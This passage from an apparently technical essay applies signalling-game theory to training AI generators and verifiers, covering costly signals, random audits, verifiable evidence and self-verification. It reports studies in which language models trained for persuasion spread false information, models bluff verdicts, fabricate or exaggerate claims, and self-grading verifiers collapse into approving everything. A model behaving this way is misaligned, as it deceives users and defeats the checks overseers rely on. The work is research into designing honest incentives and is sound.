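| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In each state, the sender's favourite act is the receiver's least favourite, and the receiver's favourite is the sender's least favourite. Suppose the sender uses signal A in state 1, signal B in state 3, and each signal half the time in state 2. The receiver responds to A with act 1, and to B with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 one-third of the time.

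On signal A, the receiver plays act 1, which averages 4.67. It would switch to act 3 if it were sure of state 1, but there is a one-in-three chance of state 2, where act 3 gets it nothing, so act 3 averages 4. On signal B, all three acts average 2, so the receiver loses nothing by mixing them. In state 1, the sender gets 5 from A and 4 from B, while in states 2 and 3 it gets 2 from either signal. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the acts carry 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information about the state.

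The equilibrium is fragile, though. The receiver could also do act 1 in response to B without losing anything, and its acts would then carry no information.

This doesn't conflict with the binary proof. In the table, the sender's favourite is act 2 in states 1 and 3 but act 3 in state 2, so the state can affect which signal it prefers. The players also have a compromise in act 1, which in state 1 is nearly as good for both of them as their best act. The generator that always wants acceptance has the same favourite in every state and no compromise available. Its message can't guide the verifier, even though the two have more in common by the same measure. They agree only about right answers, so C is 0.5 when right and wrong answers are equally likely.

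So C is a good predictor across many random games but a poor guide to a particular one. It leaves out how much each player's ranking of the acts changes from state to state, which Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure separately. They also found informative equilibria in games where the sender ideally wants the same act in every state, because with three acts the players can compromise. The binary proof therefore shouldn't be applied to a verifier with a third option, such as sending an answer to a human reviewer.

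Reversed rankings are a weaker conflict than strictly opposed payoffs. In a zero-sum game, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the signal carries no information even if the sender can commit to a strategy in advance.

Players may never reach an informative equilibrium even when one exists. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015), the same pair simulated populations evolving under the replicator dynamics, with 1,000 random starting points per game. Communication again became more common as C rose. At C = 0, about 10,000 of half a million runs were still communicating at the end, but none had settled at an informative Nash equilibrium. In most of them, receivers learned to exploit the signals, senders changed what the signals meant, and receivers learned again, in a repeating cycle. The lowest C at which a run settled at an informative equilibrium was 0.22.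 When the researchers added mutation, communication at C = 0 disappeared.

### What language models do with a bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. In each game, the model received the state to six decimal places, the bias and both players' payoffs, and wrote one message. The researchers used five levels of bias and 200 states. In the main runs, the instructions were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. The main runs and some further tests produced 39,569 messages.

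The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from the messages which state each one tended to go with. The table shows how much information the messages carry, on a scale where 0 is pooling and 1 means the receiver can tell which of 20 equal bins the state is in. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information at that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
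|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, which the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal too much.

Most messages were numbers, and the number was typically the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With a bias of 0.12, a model following this rule reports a state of 0.50 as 0.62. The report is false, but a receiver who knows the rule can subtract 0.12 and recover the state exactly.

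The receiver must also be able to read the code. When the researchers replaced their procedure with one that used only sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, the same messages looked close to babbling, because embeddings don't preserve the value of a number.

Reporting the state plus the bias isn't an equilibrium, because once the receiver subtracts the bias of 0.12, the sender would do better to add 0.24. The models didn't make this adjustment, and telling them to maximise their payoff made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

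Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it should have. With that hint, the four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula instead of working it out, since it is standard textbook material. None of them adopted the equilibrium without the hint.

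One explanation is that nobody had trained these models in this game, and they had learned elsewhere to answer questions by giving the number. A model that falls back on this habit will reveal the state even when its stated payoff favours vagueness.

But the experiment gave the models no reason to be vague. If the receiver learns to decode the sender's messages, a sender that reveals everything loses only b², which is 0.014 at the highest bias, compared with 0.050 in the equilibrium. If the receiver takes numbers literally, the sender gets its ideal outcome by adding the bias to the true value. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

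*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies simple reinforcement learners trained in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a finite set of states. Once the bias is large enough to matter, their strategies never settle. Senders in some states adopt the messages used in higher states, and senders in states near the middle then switch to other messages to distinguish themselves. In the simulations, this ended in a cycle at every level of bias rather than at an equilibrium.

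### A generator trained on acceptance

A generator that has only been instructed to win acceptance may therefore still give informative answers by default, whereas training it to win acceptance changes that default.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained language models to play a prosecutor persuading a juror in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor could draw only on a supplied set of evidence. Its reward was the rise in the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt over three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, and did not depend on whether its claims were true. After 100 training steps, the prosecutors used more false information, misrepresentation and pressure, as judged by another language model. The increase was larger when the juror was harder to persuade.

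This is a courtroom exercise, not a test of self-checking, but the incentive is the same as in the binary proof. Skill at persuading one receiver may also carry over to other receivers. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained to persuade one larger Llama model also became more persuasive to models from Mistral and Qwen. A developer therefore can't count on avoiding the problem by switching verifiers after training.

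If the verifier doesn't adapt, the generator can learn which wordings get wrong answers accepted. If the verifier in the earlier example came to accept 90% of wrong answers instead of 50%, its verdicts would no longer carry any information about correctness, but its overall acceptance rate would rise from 78% to 90%. Anyone watching only that rate would see an improvement. If the same model produces the verdicts and is trained on them as its reward, the reward would rise too.

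If the verifier does adapt, it learns to discount the generator's claims. With some ground-truth labels, it can easily measure a steady exaggeration, like the one in *Truthful AI Advisors*, and subtract it. But if the generator is still being trained for acceptance, training rewards it for exaggerating more after each correction. Confidence reports can't go above 100%, so if this continues, right and wrong answers end up with the same report, and subtracting an offset can't separate them.

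## Can costs or checks replace shared interests?

When a generator is rewarded for acceptance whether its answer is right or wrong, its best message is the same in both cases, so unchecked messages with no sending cost carry no information about correctness. Shared interests would solve this problem, but so would anything that lowers the payoff from a message when it is false, as a cost or a check can.

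### What a strong claim has to cost

Suppose the generator receives a reward of A if the verifier accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is right, and nothing if the verifier rejects it. The generator can attach a strong claim, such as "I am certain", which reduces its reward by c₁ if the answer is right and by c₂ if it is wrong. The verifier accepts only answers that come with the claim.

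If the answer is right, making the claim brings the generator A − c₁, so it is worth making when c₁ is at most A. If the answer is wrong, it brings A − c₂, so it isn't worth making when c₂ is at least A. The claim therefore separates right answers from wrong ones when

c₁ ≤ A ≤ c₂.

The verifier cannot gain by changing its rule, since every answer with the claim is right and every answer without it is wrong. The generator still gains from acceptance whether its answer is right or wrong, so the players' interests are no closer than before.

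This reasoning comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell productive workers from unproductive ones but can see their education. An unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive one 2, and the employer pays workers what it believes they are worth. Education of level y costs an unproductive worker y, but a productive one only y/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, reaching it raises a worker's wage by 1, so A is 1. Any required level between 1 and 2 then separates the two groups. At 1.2, an unproductive worker would pay 1.2 to gain 1, while a productive one would pay only 0.6.

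Such signals can be wasteful. If half the workers are productive and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With a required education level of 1.2, productive workers get 1.4 after paying for their education, and unproductive ones get 1. All the workers are worse off, although the employer now knows who is productive.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for displays such as the peacock's tail, which he called handicaps. Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) put the idea into mathematical form. In one of his examples, a male has a chance of survival q, and advertising at level a changes it to qᵃ. Raising a from 1 to 2 cuts a strong male's chance from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of 20%, but a weak male's from 0.3 to 0.09, a loss of 70%. Grafen points out that the signal could not work if it harmed good and bad males equally.

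### Why length and effort are not enough

A long answer uses as many tokens when it is wrong as when it is right, so c₁ and c₂ are equal. If this shared cost is below A, the generator always writes a long answer, and if it is above A, the generator never does. Either way, the length of an answer carries no information about whether it is correct. If the verifier requires more detail, the generator will add it to right and wrong answers alike.

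A message that costs the same for right and wrong answers can separate them only if acceptance is worth more to the generator when the answer is right. Számadó, Zachar and Penn call this a differential benefit in *A general signalling theory* (2025). Suppose a developer gives the generator a reward of 1 for each accepted answer but later takes back half if the answer proves wrong. A message that costs 0.7 is then worth sending only with a right answer. The developer must find out which answers were wrong, so this needs ground-truth labels as well as a cost.

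Effort was a better signal when people did the writing, because capable workers needed less of it to write a good proposal. According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), proposals written for a particular job worked as signals of the kind Spence described until language models made writing almost effortless. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. The tool made letters match the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers relied more on work histories, which a writing tool can't improve.

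### Only liars need to pay

The condition c₁ ≤ A ≤ c₂ allows c₁ to be zero, so honest signals don't have to be wasteful, as *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed. The paper's simplest example is a signal that costs nothing up to the sender's true quality and is lethal above it. Everyone then signals their true quality at no cost. The penalty needn't be lethal, but the cost has to rise steeply just above the sender's true quality.

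Számadó and colleagues argue that biologists, including Grafen himself, misread his model as proof that signals are honest because they are costly. In the model, signals stay honest because a weak male would lose more by cheating than he would gain. The distinction matters for a designer too, because penalising the generator for every confident statement would punish right answers for no benefit.

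Lachmann and colleagues use sparrows to show how a penalty might fall only on liars. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights and takes few resources to grow, but other sparrows can test him by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. Statements that a receiver can check can therefore be easy to produce. A peahen can't test a male's genes before she mates, so the peacock's signal must itself be hard to produce.

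Penalties from receivers have a drawback, though. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds get into costly fights too.

### How often to check

A random check can charge the generator for lies without charging it for the truth. Let q be the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer presented as right, and let F be the penalty the generator then pays on top of losing acceptance. Lying brings the generator

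(1 − q)A − qF = A − q(A + F),

while admitting that the answer is wrong brings nothing. Lying therefore doesn't pay once

q ≥ A/(A + F).

With A = 1 and F = 3, the designer needs to check one answer in four. Raising F to 9 reduces that to one in ten. With no penalty (F = 0), the designer would have to check every answer.

These figures hold only if a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share d of errors, the designer has to check a share A/[(A + F)d] of the answers. The models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images caught only 29% of their own wrong answers. At that rate, the designer would have to check 86% of answers if F = 3, and even checking every answer would not be enough if F = 1.

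A check may also flag right answers by mistake, with probability f. At the lowest checking rate that deters lying, a generator with a right answer expects to earn A(1 − f/d). If the check catches half of wrong answers (d = 0.5) and flags a tenth of right ones (f = 0.1), that is 80% of A. If it flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, the generator expects to earn nothing from a right answer, however large the penalty.

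As before, a generator that is unsure whether its answer is right needs a stronger deterrent than one that knows. For it to withhold answers with less than a chance t of being right, the chance of exposing an error has to be

q = A / [(1 − t)(A + F)].

With A = 1 and F = 3, checks must expose half of all wrong answers to reach t = 0.5, and all of them to reach t = 0.75. Raising t above 0.75 requires a larger penalty.

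### The verifier needs a reason to check

If checking uses resources, it is worthwhile only when there are enough errors to find. If the threat of checks removes all the errors, the verifier does better by not checking, and the generator can then lie again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem as a game between a solver (the generator) and an auditor (the verifier).

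In their model, the auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer and pays a cost for every audit. It may also pay a further charge for auditing a right answer. If neither player's behaviour is already settled by its own payoffs, the only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random. The auditor checks just often enough that the solver doesn't care whether it lies, which in the notation above is A/(A + F). The solver's answers are right with probability

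(catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + charge for auditing a right answer).

The solver's penalty F does not appear in this formula. The table shows the formula's results when A is 1, an audit costs 1 and there is no further charge.

| Penalty F | Reward for a catch | Answers audited | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
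| 3 | 20 | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |

A harsher penalty doesn't change the number of errors, but more of them go undetected because the auditor responds by checking less. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching an error halves the number of errors. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance, for example by having a program test a random quarter of all answers regardless of the recent error rate. The auditor then needs no incentive because it no longer chooses how often to check.

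The random equilibrium is also hard to reach by training, and Agarwal and colleagues note that players do not generally move towards it. They therefore added a controller that chose among eight sets of rewards during training. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, could write a program or abstain, and the auditor could write a test meant to make the program fail. With the controller, the share of samples that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Under three schemes with fixed rewards, that share ended between 59.8% and 62.2%.

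On a separate coding benchmark, the solver trained with the controller gave wrong programs on 56.8% of tasks, compared with 84.0% for one trained on a fixed reward for correctness. But the controller-trained solver abstained much more often and solved fewer tasks. Each result comes from a single training run. The rewards came from running the programs on ground-truth tests, so the experiment does not show how to do without outside labels.

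### Evidence that the generator supplies

The generator can sometimes supply evidence that the verifier can check, such as a proof or a counterexample. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that checkable evidence can lead a sender to reveal the whole truth, even if the sender always wants to look as good as possible. This result is known as unravelling.

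Suppose answers come in three equally common qualities, 1, 2 and 3. The generator can either prove its answer's true quality or disclose nothing. The verifier's trust in an answer equals the answer's expected quality given what the generator discloses, and the generator acts to maximize that trust.

1. If the generator never offers proof, the verifier's trust is the average, 2. With an answer of quality 3, the generator would do better to prove it and get 3.
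2. Silence then means that the quality is 1 or 2, so trust in a silent answer falls to 1.5. With an answer of quality 2, the generator now does better to prove it as well.
3. Silence then means that the quality is 1, so the verifier knows the quality of every answer.

Letting the generator prove the quality of its answers reliably separates good answers from bad ones only if the verifier can respond to small differences in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail when the receiver has only two actions. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer when it expects a quality of at least 2 and rejects it otherwise. In one equilibrium, the generator never offers proof and the verifier accepts everything, including answers of quality 1. The generator gains nothing by proving that an answer has quality 3, because the verifier would accept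 it anyway. In another equilibrium, the generator proves every answer of quality 2 or 3 and the verifier rejects any answer without proof. Which outcome occurs depends on how the verifier interprets silence.

Unravelling also stops when the generator may have no proof to offer, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose it lacks proof half the time, whatever the quality of its answer. It still proves answers of quality 2 and 3 when it can. Silence now comes either from an answer without proof, with an average quality of 2, or from an answer of quality 1 that the generator could have proved. The first case has probability 1/2 and the second 1/6, so the expected quality after silence is

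(1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 1) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 1.75.

Answers of quality 1 can therefore be mixed in with answers that have no proof and get a trust of 1.75, the same as an answer of quality 3 without proof. This is common for language models because many true answers have no short proof.

Proof has a similar effect when giving it lowers the generator's payoff. If every generator can give a proof but loses 0.6 by doing so, proving an answer of quality 3 is still worthwhile, since it brings 2.4, more than silence does. Once generators prove all answers of quality 3, silence brings 1.5, while proving an answer of quality 2 would bring only 1.4. Unravelling therefore stops after one step, and the verifier can't tell qualities 1 and 2 apart. If checking lowers the verifier's payoff, the verifier also faces the auditor's problem.

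### Language models with partly checkable claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies how language models behave in settings between free talk and full proof. In its game, MixTalk, a sender model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to a receiver model, which has to estimate its true attributes. The smaller version has 12 attributes, six of them checkable, but the receiver can make only two to four checks. The sender incurs a cost for each claim and a penalty if a perfect check contradicts it, while the receiver incurs a cost for each check. The sender gains when the receiver's estimates are accurate on some attributes and inflated on others.

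Mahmud and colleagues measured three ways of misleading the receiver. Fabrication is a false claim about something the receiver can check, exaggeration is a false claim about something it can't, and omission is leaving an attribute out. The table gives each sender's scores in the smaller version, weighted by how much the attributes matter to its payoff.

| Sender | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Average payoff |
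|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Three of the five senders exaggerated more than they fabricated, as one would expect when only fabrication is risky. Lying didn't earn senders much more, though. GPT-4.1 mini made almost no false claims and still earned most of what the best sender did.

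To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5 mini under three sets of rules. Fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply under free talk, which had no checks. When the receiver could see the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this full disclosure, less accurate in MixTalk and least accurate with free talk. The receiver also doubted more true claims when checking was weaker. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so other pairs may respond differently.

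Unravelling would make such omissions useless, because the receiver would assume the worst about anything left out. The receivers in MixTalk didn't assume the worst. In the 24-attribute version, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated missing attributes at about their average value. That may be partly reasonable, since claims cost the sender something and an omitted attribute isn't necessarily bad, but it lets a sender hide its weakest points.

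Checking too much also lowered payoffs. As a receiver in the smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini had an accuracy of 0.83, close to the best model's 0.86. But it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other receiver, and its average payoff was −0.20, while the others earned between 0.36 and 0.56.

### When only one verdict can be checked

Some claims are much easier to check than their opposites. For example, one failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that the program is bug-free. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examine what happens when both kinds of claim are rewarded but only one can be checked.

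In the coding task, a model reads a short Python function and its specification. It can answer "correct" without giving a reason, or "buggy" with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. Although the model is judging someone else's program, it is the sender in the signalling game because its verdict is the message that an automatic checker has to assess. The model always receives a reward of b for answering "correct", even when it is bluffing about a buggy program. For answering "buggy", it receives r if the checker accepts the counterexample and nothing otherwise.

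Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, an honest attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If k of n answers are bluffs, the expected amount by which a bluff beats that average is

[(n − k)/n] · (b − pr).

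Training therefore favours bluffing when pr/b is below 1 and honest attempts when it is above 1. One of the coding models starts with p = 0.735, so with b set at 0.3, r must be above about 0.41 for training to favour honest attempts. The reward for successful attempts has to make up for the attempts that fail.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions. Two used code, and four used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A proof can support either verdict in the logic task, but they deliberately gave a reward of b for an unproved "derivable" to make the task resemble the coding one. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts on 20% or less of the items where bluffing was possible. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also avoided collapse.

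In the seventh condition, the model received the sure payment for saying "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and abstaining earns 0. Adding λ to every payoff changes none of the comparisons and gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the threshold is λ = p/(1 − p). A model that answers 70.1% of problems correctly should learn to abstain on everything once λ is above about 2.34, although one run slightly past the threshold kept answering. A penalty meant to prevent false confidence can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" to problems it can solve. In a related test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a positive reward for abstaining, and it ended up abstaining almost every time.

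### A checker against a lottery

Runs slightly below the threshold can survive because the checker rewards improvement. To show this, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gave any honest verdict a reward of r with a fixed probability, equal to the model's initial p. Both had the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's rose when the model's evidence got better.

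On the easier logic task, p began at 0.77. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. The checker had raised p to about 0.87, which brought the ratio to about 1.06. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honesty or less. The researchers describe this as a race between bluffs replacing honest attempts and honest attempts getting better; if the honest attempts disappear first, the model has none left to improve.

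The checker can't make up for every shortfall. At a ratio of 0.80, every run collapsed. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived, and runs that looked alike for the first 30 steps ended differently. Before running a harder version of the task, the researchers predicted that each run at 0.92 had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three recovered, although they ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended near zero.

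### The early dip and the harm of overpaying

Even above the threshold, honesty can fall before it rises. The verdict "correct" is a bluff on a buggy program but the right answer on a working one. When training teaches the model to approve working programs, it also pushes the model to approve buggy ones. At first, honesty therefore rises only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards items on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the push from working programs. As the model settles on "correct" for those programs, κ shrinks and the threshold falls back towards 1.

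The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter coding model. The last column is the mutual information between the model's verdicts and the truth, calculated from the previous two columns assuming that buggy and working programs are equally common.

| Training | Ratio pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Working programs called correct | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 80% | 0.16 |
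| Both kinds of program | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Both kinds of program | 1.25 | 39%, still rising | 97% | 0.16 |
| Both kinds of program | 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 0.21 |
| Both kinds of program | 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 0.15 |
| Buggy programs only | 1.25 | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model labelled buggy fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps before it began to recover. Training only on buggy programs removed the dip, but the model then labelled every program buggy. The researchers' honesty measure counts only buggy programs, so the model got a perfect score even though its labels carried no information about correctness.

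Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a milder version of the same effect. At a ratio of 3, the model caught 93% of buggy programs but called more than half of the working ones buggy, so its verdicts carried less information than at a ratio of 2. A second coding model approved only 52% of working programs at a ratio of 3. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements made before training that this harm would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 in both models.

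They suggest setting a high reward at first, with the checker in place, and reducing it once the model's evidence has improved. On the harder logic task, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, at a ratio where runs without the high-reward phase ended at 20% to 47%. This ratio is calculated with the original p. After the high-reward phase, the model's success rate had risen from 0.66 to 0.77, which put it above the threshold.

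These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from one run. The threshold also depends on the training method. Standard GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, which would move the threshold to r = b on the easier logic task. A designer would therefore need to measure p and test the reward on the model in question before relying on the simple rule.

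### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that bluffs on every item might have lost the ability to tell true from false, or it might only have stopped reporting the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, before reinforcement learning to recognise which statements were derivable in the easier logic task. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

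The probe still ranked a random derivable statement above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the distinction even though their verdicts barely reflected it any more. But the scores for underivable statements had risen, so with its original cutoff the probe classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable. Someone using the probe to check the model's verdicts would have to move the cutoff, and would probably need some ground-truth labels to choose the new one.

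## Does training one model in both roles give them the right common interest?

When the generator's reward depends on acceptance and the verifier's on accuracy, their interests conflict. A developer might try to remove the conflict by training one model in both roles on a single reward. The roles then share an interest, but the reward may favor agreement between them rather than correct answers.

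### Two ways to earn approval

Suppose a model earns 1 whenever it approves its own answer. Let G(y) be the probability that it gives answer y, and V(y) the probability that it then approves y. Its expected reward is Σ G(y) · V(y), and a small change in the weights changes that by about

Σ ΔG(y) · V(y) + Σ G(y) · ΔV(y).

The left-hand sum is the gain when the generator gives more of the answers that the verifier already approves. The right-hand sum is the gain when the verifier approves more of the answers that the generator already gives. If the verifier is a separate model with fixed weights, the right-hand sum is zero.

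A model rewarded for its verifier's approval can gain more by making the verifier lenient than by improving its answers. In the earlier example, the generator was right 70% of the time and the verifier accepted 78% of its answers. A perfect generator would raise the acceptance rate only to 90%, because this verifier rejects one right answer in ten. A verifier that approved everything would raise it to 100% with no improvement in the answers. This is pooling by the verifier, since the verdict no longer depends on the answer. An approval reward does not penalize this, but in the consensus game, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, the generator is asked for a wrong answer half the time, so a verifier that always says "correct" is wrong half the time.

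Suppose instead that the verifier receives a reward of 1 only when its verdict matches a ground-truth label. Approving everything then gives it an average reward of 0.7 in this example, and it can get more only by judging more accurately.

### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, saw the verifier's standards give way in practice. They trained a model to follow instructions, using prompts that often set several requirements at once. Before training, another model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist covers the number of bullets, the topic and the banned word. With K items, and a verdict Jₖ of 1 for yes and 0 for no on item k, the basic reward is

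R = (1/K) · Σ Jₖ.

A response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3 if the verifier judges it correctly. The self-verifying version also gives partial credit, but scales it down to widen the gap in reward between partial and complete success.

Dash and colleagues used Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, as both generator and verifier. They tracked its progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, so the score didn't depend on the model's own judgement of its answers. Without safeguards, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the verifier drifts towards answering yes to almost every item on every response.

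They give two causes. First, the generator and verifier start with the same biases, so the verifier may be most overconfident about the responses the generator produces most readily. A verifier can therefore look reliable on a standard test set but be unreliable on the responses it has to score. The second cause is the right-hand sum above, which they call gradient coupling. The same update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the verdicts more lenient, and nothing in the reward favours improving the responses.

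Another of their experiments helps separate these causes by using a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier. This copy had the generator's biases, but training could not make it more lenient. After 200 steps the generator scored 73.83%, almost exactly its starting score. It reached 82.41% with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and 84.00% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that coupling caused the collapse, and that even without coupling the model had little to learn from its own verdicts.

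### What the safeguards can and can't do

To stabilise self-verification, Dash and colleagues combined four measures:

- **Repeated votes.** The verifier judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on responses for which the right verdict on each item is already known.
- **Replay.** The model's own recent responses join the verifier's training data, with labels taken from its votes. An item counts as a yes if at least 75% of the votes say yes, and as a no if at most 37.5% do. With eight votes, training leaves out items that get four or five yeses.
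- **An anti-collapse penalty.** If a response fails its checklist overall, training lowers the yes rate on any of its items that got at least one yes vote.

The table shows IFEval scores after 100 steps.

| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled examples and replay, three votes | 76.27% |
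| Labelled examples and replay, eight votes | 77.02% |

The best result is 3.1 points above the starting score, compared with a 10-point gain in 200 steps with the larger outside verifier. The unprotected model took 400 steps to fall to 55.1%, so runs of 100 steps don't show how long the safeguards keep working.

The safeguards also differ in how much they depend on the verifier they are meant to correct. If the verifier output "yes" for every item, every response would count as a complete success and the penalty would have no effect. Replay would label every item "yes". Only the labelled examples, which don't come from the model, would still contain a "no". Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such labels as an anchor.

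### Solutions that are easy to judge

Accurate verdicts are not enough either, as Singh and colleagues found when they trained a model to write programs and compare them in pairs. For each problem, the model wrote several solutions and then scored some of them side by side. As generator, it earned 1 for a program that passed every ground-truth test. As verifier, it gave each program in a pair a score v between 0 and 1, and the tests supplied the true value y, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The verifier's reward was

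½ · Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores within 0.2 of the truth.

The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call "Safe Bet Collapse". Without it, the verifier learned to give every program a score of 0.5, which earns half the maximum reward whether or not the program works, but gives no information about which programs do. A verifier with even slight evidence would earn more on average by moving its score towards the likelier answer, so 0.5 is probably a suboptimal strategy that training gets stuck on. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

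The other failure, the "Empty Solution Loop", came from pairs in which both programs were wrong. The generator could drift towards empty or trivially wrong programs, which the verifier could easily and correctly reject. If the two rewards count equally, a model that solves 20% of problems and earns 0.6 as a verifier gets 0.8 in total. If it instead submits only empty programs and rejects them all, it gets 0 as a generator and 1 as a verifier, for a higher total of 1. Its verdicts are then always accurate, but they carry no information because they are all the same.

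Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the generator never solves a problem, there are no such pairs and the verifier gets no reward. A verifier that gives every program full marks gets only half the maximum reward on a pair with one correct and one incorrect program. The verifier's reward therefore depends on both the generator's success and the accuracy of the verdicts, as measured by the tests.

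Joint training improved the model as both a generator and a verifier. Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight samples per problem, four for solving and four for judging, and compared it with a model that used all eight for solving. On first attempts, the jointly trained model solved 8.7 percentage points more of the CodeContests problems and nearly 3 points more on two versions of LiveCodeBench. Joint training also worked better when the model learned to judge pairs of programs rather than single programs. When each model chose among 16 of its own solutions on the older LiveCodeBench set, the one trained on pairs was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the one trained on single programs.

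Training a model to judge answers may also improve the answers it gives. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for verifying its own answers made it about as good at generating answers as standard generation training did.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Tests can settle whether a program works, but most written mathematical proofs have no such test. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started from expert judgement and built a training process around it:

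1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. They trained a verifier to describe a proof's flaws and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'.
3. A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
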